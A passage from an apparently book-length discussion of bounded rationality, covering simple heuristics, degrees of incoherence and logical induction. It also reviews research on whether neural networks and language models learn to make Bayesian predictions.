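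The best program may not contain any credences. For a busy mechanic, it could be the card on the workshop wall. This is further evidence against the procedure claim, but comparing programs still requires probabilities. If nine letters in ten had a full second before the gate, the slow method alone would sort 85.5 per cent of all letters correctly and beat the quick one. So a version of the standard claim still holds, in which expected utility ranks programs rather than individual thoughts.

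The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to the human mind in a method they call *resource-rational analysis*. A researcher identifies the problem that a mental process solves, lists the ways the brain might solve it and the resources each would use, and works out which best balances benefits against resources used. The researcher then compares that solution with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

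*Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, by Eberhardt and Danks, describes a puzzle that shows the appeal of this approach. Suppose the evidence in an experiment should give people credences of 30, 30 and 40 per cent in three hypotheses. If everyone picked the most probable one, they would all give the same answer. In experiments of this kind, though, about 40 per cent of people typically pick it, and about 30 per cent pick each of the others. One possible explanation is that comparing hypotheses takes effort, so each person settles for the first that comes to mind, and more probable hypotheses come to mind more often. These people would be right 34 per cent of the time instead of 40, but the effort saved may be worth the loss of accuracy.

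Eberhardt and Danks warn that if researchers weaken the standard of rationality to fit such results, that standard no longer favours the Bayesian model over others. Researchers might also adjust their assumptions about how much time and memory reasoning takes until any behaviour looks optimal. Such an explanation is much more convincing if they have measured these demands separately.

### One good reason

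The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that simple rules can sometimes give *better* answers than complicated ones, even when thinking takes no effort. Thinking less therefore doesn't always involve the trade-off between accuracy and effort described so far. They study *ecological rationality*, or how well a way of thinking fits the environment in which people use it. In *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) contrast this with Bayesian decision theory, which they think treats one policy as best everywhere.

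The best-known example is a rule called *take-the-best*. Suppose someone has to guess which of two German cities is larger. They know some facts about each, such as whether it has a football team in the top division. These facts are *cues*, and the *validity* of a cue is how often it points to the right city when it points to either. If only one city in a pair has a top team, and that city is larger in 87 out of 100 such pairs, the validity of the cue is 87 per cent. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, set out the rule in three steps:

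1. Look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue that distinguishes the two cities.
3. Choose the city that this cue favours.

The person ignores every remaining cue, even if all of them favour the other city.

Todd and Gigerenzer's *Simple heuristics* reports a comparison of four methods on 20 data sets, including the one about German cities. Multiple regression gives each cue the weight that best fits past data and adds up the results. Tallying just counts the cues for and against each option. Another method works like take-the-best but looks at the cues in random order.

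| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did best on the data used to fit it, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, where take-the-best was more accurate. Regression had *overfitted*, meaning its weights reflected chance patterns in the old data as well as real ones.

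Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by dividing the squared error of a method into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

*Bias* is how far the method's average answer, over all the samples of data it might receive, is from the truth. *Variance* is how much the answers change from one sample to another. *Noise* is the part that no method can predict.

Ignoring evidence can make an estimate more accurate. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, and someone estimates this figure from the share of heads in ten tosses. The estimate has no bias, so its expected squared error equals its variance, which is 0.4 × 0.6 / 10, or 0.024. Always guessing 30 per cent, regardless of the tosses, has no variance and a bias of 0.1, so its squared error is only 0.01. After 100 tosses, however, the variance of the observed share falls to 0.0024, and counting heads is much more accurate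 than the fixed guess.

Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring how the cues depend on each other. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a version that takes these dependencies into account when ordering the cues. On the German cities, it did no better than the complicated methods that take-the-best had beaten. But ignoring dependencies does not always help. In an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated, the original rule had no bias but still did worse than the modified one.

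The formula also explains the results only loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bias and variance add up this way for squared errors but combine differently when answers are either right or wrong, as when people compare cities.

### Simple rules as extreme priors

These results count against the view that more calculation is always better, but regression is not the same as well-informed Bayesian updating. It is a form of least squares, which resembles Bayesian updating only when the prior is extremely wide. Todd and Gigerenzer themselves say that simple rules did nearly as well as sophisticated Bayesian methods.

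Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, prove that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian models. For tallying, they assume that the person knows which way each cue points, but not how much weight it deserves. The prior for each weight is half of a bell curve, with its peak at zero and an adjustable width. If the curve is extremely wide, the data determine the weights almost entirely, and the result is close to ordinary regression. If it is extremely narrow, the data hardly favor any of the weights it allows over the others, so the average weight for every cue approaches about 0.8 times the curve's width, whatever the data are. In the limit the weights are equal, and weighting the cues gives the same answer as counting them.

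If tallying succeeds because it resembles a strong prior, a somewhat weaker prior should do better, because it lets the data have some influence. Parpart and colleagues tested this on the same 20 data sets, and intermediate priors did best on every one, with both small and large samples. They conclude that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it. They also found that take-the-best predicted house prices better than regression after 20 training comparisons, but worse after 100.

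This supports the explanation claim better than the match between least squares and an enormously wide prior does, because here the Bayesian account led to a successful prediction about which methods would do better. The support is weaker for take-the-best than for tallying, because the prior alone doesn't produce take-the-best. Parpart and colleagues use a prior that makes the model ignore connections between cues, but they have to separately add the rule of following the single strongest cue.

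A person would also have to choose how strong to make the prior. In the simulations, the best strength is somewhere between the extremes, but it was found by checking accuracy on test comparisons that nobody could see in advance. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain could use the intermediate models. If these models require too much computation, take-the-best may be the best program available to a person even though a better prior exists.

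### Whether more coherence is always better

Bayesians often advise bounded agents to come as close to the ideal as they can. This advice faces a general difficulty that economists call the *problem of the second best*. When people can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse. The walker in the maze faces this problem when he abandons the left-hand rule for a single turn along the shortest path.

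Coherence is a good test of the advice, because a person with thousands of beliefs is unlikely to be fully coherent. The person described earlier has a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, and the table compares three changes they could make. The penalties are squared errors, and the last column shows the certain loss on two tickets, each of which pays $100 if it wins.

| Credences in A and not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false | Certain loss |
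|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.30 (original) | 0.1525 | 1.0525 | $5 |
| 0.74 and 0.29 | 0.1517 | 1.0517 | $3 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.1513 | 1.0513 | $0 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.1250 | 1.1250 | $0 |

Lowering the credences in A and not-A equally improves accuracy on every measure, even if the person stops before reaching coherence. Lowering only the credence in not-A, to 0.25, also makes the person coherent, but less accurate than before if A is false. So whether becoming more coherent is guaranteed to improve accuracy depends on how the person does it.

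The philosopher Julia Staffel has developed a general account of degrees of incoherence. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel 2015) compares several measures. One kind is based on how far a person's credences are from the nearest coherent ones. Another is based on the guaranteed loss a bookmaker could impose on that person, adjusted for the size of the bets, because doubling the stakes would double the loss without making the person less coherent. Staffel recommends one measure of each kind.

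In her later book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel argues that anyone with incoherent credences can move them towards coherence in some way that is certain to make them more accurate and that reduces the person's exposure to guaranteed losses. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks this argument for reducing incoherence needs a small change. Staffel's result is a good answer to the worry that coherence is worthless to people who can never fully achieve it.

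Incoherent people also need a way to learn from evidence. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that conditionalization isn't defined for them. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in "E and H", 0.2 in "E but not H" and 0.5 in E. After learning E, their credence in H becomes 0.4 if they divide 0.2 by their old credence in E, but 0.5 if they rescale their credences in the two remaining possibilities to add up to 1. For a coherent person, these methods always agree. De Bona and Staffel extend Lewis's betting argument to describe a property that an updating plan should have whether or not the person starts out coherent.

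A person can know that their credences could be improved without being able to find the improvement. Checking whether two credences are coherent is easy, but with many connected propositions even this check is NP-hard. The gain may also be tiny, as in the table, so a person with a few minutes to spare would probably do better to look for more evidence about A.

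## Logical induction as an alternative to Bayesian updating

The axioms of probability apply to credences about mathematics as well as those about everyday matters like rain, but nobody can obey them in mathematics. For example, arithmetic determines the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi, so the claim that this digit is a 7 is either true in every possibility or false in every possibility. The axioms therefore require a credence of 1 in the claim if it is true and 0 if it is false, even from someone who hasn't calculated the digit. They also require a credence of 1 in every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

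Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give each possible value a credence of 10 per cent, but this is incoherent because coherence requires a credence of 0 or 1. A coherent person therefore can't learn anything by calculating the digit. Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit raised the same difficulty.

Mathematicians are often in this position. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, recall that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they felt tempted to raise their credence that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but they couldn't use Bayes' theorem to work out by how much. They call this kind of doubt *logical uncertainty*. A person who knows exactly what program a computer is running may still be unsure of its output because they haven't worked out what the program does. Thinking can remove that doubt,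 but it can't remove doubt about an input determined by a coin toss.

According to the Dutch book argument, all such doubt is irrational. Suppose a person with a credence of 10 per cent in the claim about pi will buy or sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit knows whether to buy or sell and is certain to win. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with this point. The test seems too strict, because nobody can pass it without knowing all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken it by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power, and by counting losses as a fault only if they can grow without limit.

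### Prices that no trader can exploit

Logical induction uses an imaginary market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a credence of 10 per cent. Each day a slow but reliable theorem prover adds some theorems to a public list. The reasoner then announces that day's prices and has to buy and sell shares at those prices.

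A *trader* is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders. It must be *efficiently computable*, meaning the time it takes to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in an order.

Traders can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents, and a trader buys ten of each for $5. The theorem prover later shows that at least one of the sentences is true. The trader's shares are now worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which.

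To value holdings like these, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. On each day, everything a trader has bought and sold so far has a total value under each labelling still possible. The trader *exploits* the prices if these values, taken across all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices, and a reasoner whose prices meet it is a *logical inductor*.

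For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 10, the trader would have risked only $5, and its gains would then grow by 50 cents a day without end. A logical inductor can lose some money to a trader like this, but it has to correct the price to keep its losses limited.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can always find suitable prices:

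1. List all the efficiently computable traders, and let trader number k join the market on day k.
2. Make a version of each trader for every budget of a whole number of dollars. The version with a budget of $b shrinks its orders so that it can never lose more than $b.
3. Combine all the versions into one big trader, multiplying the orders of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
4. On each day n, search for prices at which the big trader's orders can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

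With these weights, the versions can lose at most $2 in total. If any one of them had unlimited gains, the big trader would too. But the last step limits the big trader's total gain to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds $1, so no trader exploits the prices.

The search in the last step succeeds because traders' orders change continuously with prices. Suppose only two traders bet on a sentence. At a price of p, one buys 3 × (0.6 − p) shares and the other buys 0.2 − p, where a negative number means selling. At 50 cents, the first buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3, so their trades cancel and together they can't gain anything. This price is an average of 0.6 and 0.2, weighted by how heavily each trader bets. For many sentences at once, a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that there are prices at which the big trader buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, neither of which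 can make a profit. The computer tries one list of prices after another until it finds one that is close enough.

### What follows from the criterion

The price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever, never owning more than one share. The prices are also coherent in the limit, with every theorem at $1. If A and B can't both be true, and their limiting prices didn't add up to the price of "A or B", a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one every day.

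Logical inductors can also learn patterns in provable statements long before the theorem prover confirms the statements. Suppose an efficient program produces one provable statement a day, but the proofs get longer and longer. The price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, even if its proof is years away. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. The price of the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7 approaches 10 cents if the digits contain no pattern that the traders could use. It moves to zero or $1 once there has been time to calculate the digit.

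Logical induction also guarantees a form of calibration. Suppose an efficient program generates a sequence of sentences that the theorem prover can prove or disprove, and infinitely many of them get a credence of about 80 per cent. If the proportion of these that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. But the proportion may not converge. If one unpredictable digit determines the truth of ten sentences, the next a hundred and the next a thousand, the right credence for each sentence is 50 per cent, but the proportion that are true can keep swinging because long runs of sentences are all true or all false.

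Logical inductors also trust their own future credences, within limits. Supposing that its credence in a sentence will later be above 95 per cent, a logical inductor now gives that sentence a credence of at least about 95 per cent. The exceptions are sentences about the reasoner's own prices, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". Traders should buy this sentence if its price is below 50 cents, since it is then true, and sell it otherwise, since it is then false. As n grows, the price gets so close to 50 cents that no trader can tell which side it is on. But if the price will be exactly 50 cents, the sentence is certainly false, so deferring to the future price would be a mistake. Putnam's recipe for defeating a predictor produces sentences of the same kind, and a logical inductor does no better on them than Ana did with her ravens.

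### Guarantees without a date

All of these results concern what happens eventually. If someone set every price to zero on the 23rd day, or on each of the first million days, the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because the damage would be finite. Solomonoff's prior can also make early mistakes, but a formula bounds their total error. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for theorems in general, how long the price will take to come within a given distance of $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is impossible.

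Unlike Solomonoff's prior, a logical inductor can run on a computer, but it is extremely slow. It searches for prices by brute force, and for each list of prices it has to check every combination of true and false for the sentences involved. There is also no way to direct the effort towards a sentence that matters for a decision. Logical induction therefore doesn't solve the mail sorter's problem of what to do with half a second. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

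### Learning without conditionalizing

Bayesian theory requires coherence from the start, whereas in logical induction coherence results from competition among traders, who make money wherever it is missing. Each trader can specialize in one kind of inconsistency and ignore everything else. The trader that bought A and B, for example, had no opinion on either. A Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to every possible observation.

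Prices don't have to change by conditionalization, either. A price may move because the theorem prover has added to its list, but also because a new trader has joined or an old one has had time for a longer calculation. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Abram Demski, who studies theories of rational agency, connects this to Jeffrey's philosophy. Radical probabilists accept that credences should obey the axioms at any one time, but deny that credences should change only by conditionalizing on observations. Logical inductors depart further from the usual theory, since they obey the axioms only approximately at any given time.

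A Bayesian can reply that any change in credence is an update on something. If half an hour's thought raises a mathematician's credence in a conjecture from 10 to 50 per cent, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, just as if the mathematician had received evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Demski agrees that one can describe every change this way, unless it starts from a credence of zero. But the description would fit a foolish change equally well, so it does not support the explanation claim. The mathematician needs some other test of whether the change was reasonable.

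The logical induction criterion is stricter than conditionalization in one respect. Readers of Demski's essay discussed a coin that lands heads once, then tails 5 times, heads 25 times, tails 125 times, and so on. Suppose someone thinks the chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, starts with equal credence in each, and conditionalizes. Their credence in 0.8 is about 0.4 per cent after six tosses and almost exactly 100 per cent after 31, and it will keep swinging like this forever. A trader who buys shares in "the chance is 0.8" below 10 cents and sells them above 90 cents gains at least 80 cents per share on every cycle. The person's credences therefore violate the criterion, even though they conditionalized correctly throughout.

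### Traders as scientific theories

In his 2024 case against Bayesianism, Ngo briefly criticized logical induction for assigning credences to propositions. In 2026 he withdrew the criticism and called logical induction a major step towards a formal account of how science works. He had come to see traders as something like scientific theories. At any given time, most theories are not yet under consideration, just as most traders have not yet joined the market. A theory can also have no implications for most questions. One commenter's example was that the law of conservation of energy can't be used to find the half-life of tritium. Several theories can be right at once about different subjects, so they don't have to share a total credence of 1. Ngo suggests that a trader's wealth is something like a theory's degree of truth.

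He lists four gaps in the comparison, the first of which concerns old evidence. Traders earn money only from bets they make after joining, so a new theory would get no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. Scientists do give a theory credit for explaining known facts, though less than for successful predictions. It would be hard to pay a trader for bets it might have made earlier, because those bets would have changed the prices for everyone else.

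The other gaps concern what traders are and how they develop. A trader can get rich by spotting inconsistent prices, without having any model of the world. New traders come from a fixed list, whereas scientists usually improve existing theories, and the improved version inherits much of the old one's credibility. Ngo wonders whether traders should be able to give money to one another or invest in one another. Finally, a trader's wealth is an imperfect measure of its accuracy. If a rich trader split its money among ten slightly different copies of itself, each would be about as accurate as the original but have only a tenth of the money.

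Another commenter thought that wealth means even less than this, because the starting budgets are arbitrary. The proof does work with the traders in any order, and the method never completely rules one out, so the order of the list is a choice much like the choice of a universal machine for Solomonoff's prior. But a trader's influence depends on its record as well as its place in the list. If a trader is $10 down on some labelling that is still open, its versions with budgets of $10 or less stop trading, and the rest have only about a thousandth of the original weight.

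The construction also leaves Ngo's original complaint about Bayesianism largely unanswered. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that a logical inductor "invents" theories only by going through every efficient method of finding patterns, which no physicist could do to look for a theory of quantum gravity.

### An extension or a replacement?

Ngo thinks he was slow to see logical induction as a replacement for Bayesian epistemology because its inventors had presented it as an extension. They had good reasons to. Their criterion is a weaker form of the rule against Dutch books, and the credences it leads to are coherent in the limit. Conditionalization also keeps a role. Dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B, for every sentence A, gives the prices of another logical inductor, which treats B as an additional axiom. In the limit, the prices can also predict observations about as well as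 Solomonoff's prior, apart from a fixed penalty. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Radical Probabilism*, which shares its title with Demski's essay, calls even Jeffrey's view "a newer form of Bayesianism".

One commenter on Ngo's proposal would keep Solomonoff induction as the ideal and treat logical induction as a candidate method for people who can't accurately judge how complex their theories are. Ngo calls logical induction a replacement mainly because Bayesian hypotheses have credences, while the traders in logical induction don't. The method does work differently in that respect, but it still produces credences, which are what the standard claim is about.

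The digit of pi is a harder case for the standard claim. The ideal credence is 0 or 1, but someone who adopted either without calculating the digit would be guessing. Until they calculate it, their sensible credence is 10 per cent, and a theory of logical uncertainty should explain why. Logical induction does, but only for digits far enough along and after an unknown number of days. In a dialogue by Demski, a strict Bayesian still hopes for a fully Bayesian treatment of logical uncertainty but admits to having none.

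## Artificial agents that are given the method or learn it

An engineer can build Bayesian updating into an artificial agent, or can train the agent on tasks where Bayesian predictions do best. Even if the training works, it may be unclear whether the agent has learned to update its credences by Bayes' rule or only to make the predictions the rule would give.

### A rule that is only a premise

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts two premises: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he doesn't accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise agrees, adds this as a third premise, and still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles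 then needs a fourth premise to connect the first three with the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on forever.

An agent could treat Bayesian updating in the same way. Suppose its credence that a pump is cracked is 0.01, and its credence in a crack given an alarm is 0.092. It might hear the alarm, be certain that rational agents conditionalize, and still leave its credence in a crack at 0.01. It could do the same even if it also believed that the rule applies to this particular alarm. At some point the agent has to change its credence, and no belief about changing it can replace that step. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the related point in 1949 that if acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, an agent would need a second rule to consult the first one intelligently.

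The tortoise's trick works on every rule, including *modus ponens*, so it is not an objection to Bayesian updating in particular. Computers avoid the problem easily because they carry out a rule instead of storing it as one more statement. In a spreadsheet that calculates posteriors, for example, Bayes' theorem is a formula that the machine runs whenever an input changes.

Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, are a less clear case. Telling a model to "update by Bayes' theorem" isn't the same as building the method in, because the instruction is just more text for the model to process, and its effect depends on how training has disposed the model to respond. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave language models both explicit statements about a coin's bias and examples of its tosses, and found that the examples had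 more influence. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a Bayesian who reads that a coin favours heads and then sees hundreds of tosses split evenly between heads and tails should also stop trusting the statement.

### Building it in

An agent can be designed only to conditionalize on each observation and take the action with the highest expected utility. AIXI is the extreme case, and no computer can run it. Researchers can run narrower versions. For example, *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (Ellis, Albright and colleagues, 2022) applies Bayesian methods to theories of language.

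Updating can also be a module that the rest of the system calls when it needs a probability. The module might be a Bayesian network, like the one for engine faults, or a *probabilistic program*, which makes random choices as it runs. A program for the pump would first choose "cracked" with probability 0.01, then choose "alarm" with probability 0.90 if it had chosen "cracked" and 0.09 if it had not. General-purpose software can work backwards from an alarm to the probability that the program chose "cracked".

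Such modules have a long history. In 1996, Bruce Abramson and colleagues described Hailfinder, a Bayesian system for forecasting severe weather. More recent work, such as *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), combines probabilistic calculation with hypotheses in ordinary language. Bayesian updating is then one component of a larger system. For example, a language model can suggest what might be wrong with an engine, and the module can calculate how probable each suggestion is.

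A module carries out its rule whenever another part of the system calls it, so the tortoise's problem doesn't arise inside it. It arises instead in the rest of the system, which has to recognize when a probability is needed, describe the situation correctly and act on the answer. If a language model describes a colleague's rereading of the first printout as a second positive test, the module will correctly calculate a credence of 50 per cent from that description, but the right credence for the actual evidence is 9 per cent.

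The last option is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. This gives the model a disposition rather than a premise, but the model contains no written statement of the rule, so its designers have to test how far the disposition extends.

Bayesian theory leaves many decisions to designers, whichever option they choose. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) points out that all Bayesian inference is approximate in practice. Dutch book arguments and Cox's axioms classify reasoning as either rational or irrational, and every approximation counts as irrational, so they can't help an engineer choose between two approximations.

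Farquhar studied neural networks, programs whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called *weights*. A Bayesian version has a probability distribution over the weights instead of one value for each. Engineers often treat the weights as independent to save computation. Under mild assumptions, three wide enough layers can still produce any distribution over predictions, because a network combines its weights in layers.

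Using an independent bell curve for each of a network's weights can also make the network harder to train. If there are a million weights and each curve has a standard deviation of 1, a random sample of the weights will almost always be between 997 and 1,003 units from the centre, so the samples form a thin shell. A common training method uses such samples to estimate how to improve the network, and their wide scatter makes the estimates unreliable. Farquhar got better results with a distribution whose samples don't form this shell.

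Because it is hard to tell in advance which approximation will do least harm, he recommends judging each by its expected utility on fresh data. The best tests are tasks that depend on skills Bayesians are supposed to have, such as learning from data that arrives in stages or identifying the most informative new observation. Russell and Subramanian similarly propose judging programs by their results.

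### Why training on predictions leads to Bayesian ones

Under some conditions a network will learn to make Bayesian predictions without anyone programming Bayes' theorem into it. Consider the following training procedure:

1. Pick a coin whose chance of landing heads is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. Toss it eleven times, and have the network predict each toss from the ones before.
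3. Charge a penalty of log₂(1/p) for each toss, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual result.
4. Do this for many coins, change the weights slightly to reduce the average penalty, and start again with new coins.

The network never receives any coin's true bias. To see what it will learn, look only at the training sequences that begin with 7 heads in 10 tosses, and let q be the fraction of them in which the next toss is also heads. If the network gives heads a probability of p after such a beginning, its average penalty on the next toss is

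q × log₂(1/p) + (1 − q) × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), so p = q. Training therefore pushes the network's prediction towards q.

It remains to find q. If a coin's chance of heads is θ, a particular sequence of h heads and t tails has a probability of θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ. Averaging this over all values of θ gives

h! × t! / (h + t + 1)!,

where h! means 1 × 2 × … × h. For 7 heads and 3 tails, this is 7! × 3!/11!. With one more head, it is 8! × 3!/12!. The second divided by the first is 8/12, or about 67 per cent. That is exactly the Bayesian prediction for someone who starts by treating every bias as equally likely, and the formula is the one Ana used for her ravens.

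Counting coins helps explain this. Of 1.1 million coins, about 100,000 will land heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and about 67,000 of those will land heads on the next toss. Coins that favour heads are more likely to be among the 100,000, in the proportions that Bayes' theorem gives. Because the sampling has already filtered the coins, the network only has to learn how often the next toss lands heads. If it predicted 70 per cent, the share of heads so far, its average penalty would be 0.922 bits, compared with 0.918 for predicting 67 per cent. Further training would tend to remove that small difference.

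The same argument works for any collection of tasks, and Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out the general form in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Each task's share of the training acts as its prior probability. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new coin only through its memory of the tosses so far. Researchers call this *meta-learning* because training produces a network that can itself learn.

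This result is stronger than the theorem that conditionalization maximizes expected accuracy as judged by a person's own prior, because here the prior matches how often the tasks really occur. But the match holds only for tasks like those in training. A network trained only on coins that land heads 20 or 80 per cent of the time would be misled by a fair coin, as would a person who considered only those two hypotheses. Designers choose a prior when they choose the training data, even if they don't write one down. The argument also assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the Bayesian prediction and that training finds it.

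### Early experiments

Ortega and colleagues used the procedure to train a very small network, with 20 memory cells, on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the points formed a grid very similar to the one for a program that just counts heads and tails. Different orders of the same tosses, such as heads then tails and tails then heads, led to almost the same point.

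Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea more thoroughly on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the ideal Bayesian behaviour. They trained networks to predict random quantities in ten of the tasks. In the other four, they trained networks to earn as much as possible from two levers that paid out at unknown rates, so the networks had to balance trying both levers against sticking with the one that looked better. Over episodes of 20 steps, the networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the ideal on all 14 tasks.

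They also tested whether the networks worked in the same way as the ideal agent by trying to translate each network's memory states into the ideal agent's, and vice versa. Translating from the network to the ideal agent worked well, but the reverse often didn't. The likely reason is that the ideal agent needs only the number of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. A network may store the two sequences differently, since training doesn't reward it for discarding the order.

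In one of their checks, an *untrained* network's memory was about as easy to translate as a trained network's for many tasks, probably because a large network with random weights already keeps a trace of everything it receives. Finding the ideal agent's information inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network has learned to use it.

Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples, which is called *in-context learning*, even though nobody designed their training text as a series of tasks. Given "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", a model will continue with "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suggested in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that to predict a document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, and that it makes the same kind of inference from a list of examples.

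They tested this with 1,000 artificial documents, each of which followed one of five hidden patterns. Models trained on these documents then received up to 64 short examples of one pattern and had to complete another example of it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The models included *Transformers*, the type of network behind modern language models. On one version of the task, a 4-layer Transformer reached 60 per cent accuracy and a 16-layer one reached 85 per cent. In-context learning failed if all the training documents had followed the same pattern, because the models then had no need to infer which pattern applied. It also failed if the examples followed a pattern that was not in the training documents, as one would expect of a Bayesian whose hypotheses did not include the true one.

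Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An ideal Bayesian trained on these documents might also pay some attention to order, because word order matters in documents, but it isn't clear why the effect would be so large.

The most ambitious of these experiments aimed at Solomonoff's prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained several types of network on sequences of up to 256 symbols. In some sequences, the chance of each bit depended on a few of the bits before it. A known Bayesian method makes the best possible predictions for these sequences, and the largest Transformer matched it. But the Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 bits. *LSTMs*, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, did better.

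Other sequences came from random programs run on a universal machine for at most 1,000 steps each. Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's predictions, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' penalties with a rough upper bound based on the length of the programs. All the networks did better than that bound. Transformers trained on these sequences also did slightly better on other tasks, such as reversing a string of symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues don't claim that their networks are universal, and they can't be, because Putnam's recipe defeats any computable predictor.

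### Close on average, far off in rare cases

Real training never reaches the lowest possible penalty. Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that if a network's total penalty is close to that minimum, its predictions are close to Bayesian ones on average over the training tasks, though they can still be terrible on a rare task.

Their proof relies on sequence openings that hardly ever occur in training. Suppose that one training sequence in a million begins in a certain way, and that a simple pattern determines how it continues. An ideal Bayesian predictor who gave this pattern a prior of one in a million would lose at most about 20 bits before learning it. A network could instead give every symbol a probability of 50 per cent for the next 10,000 steps. This would raise its average penalty over all training sequences by at most 0.01 bits, so its trainers would be unlikely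 to detect the fault from the average.

For a network that approximates Solomonoff's prior, the possible error doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program for the task. Li and Teng think this helps explain why models can do very well on benchmarks but badly on unusual problems. Designers can add examples of a rare but important task to the training data, which in effect raises its prior.

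### Whether language models update as Bayesians

An ideal Bayesian who has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If it lands heads, this will rise to 9/13, and if it lands tails, it will fall to 8/13. The average, weighted by the chances of heads and tails, is

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3.

So the Bayesian never expects a future prediction to be higher or lower, on average, than the present one. This is the *martingale property*.

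Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions should satisfy. They give the example of a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have finished. The company has a language model invent results for the other 50, one after another, to decide whether to stop early. Inventing patients adds no information, so the model's prediction for the hundredth patient should on average be the same as for the fifty-first. In three experiments with simple artificial data, models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated the property in some settings. Their predictions were stable over short series of invented results but drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

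However, a Bayesian has to satisfy this version of the property only if they assume that the order of the observations doesn't matter. Someone who thinks the nurses in the trial are gradually improving can coherently expect the hundredth patient to do better than the fifty-first. The experiments therefore rule out a Bayesian who knows that order doesn't matter, but not one with stranger assumptions.

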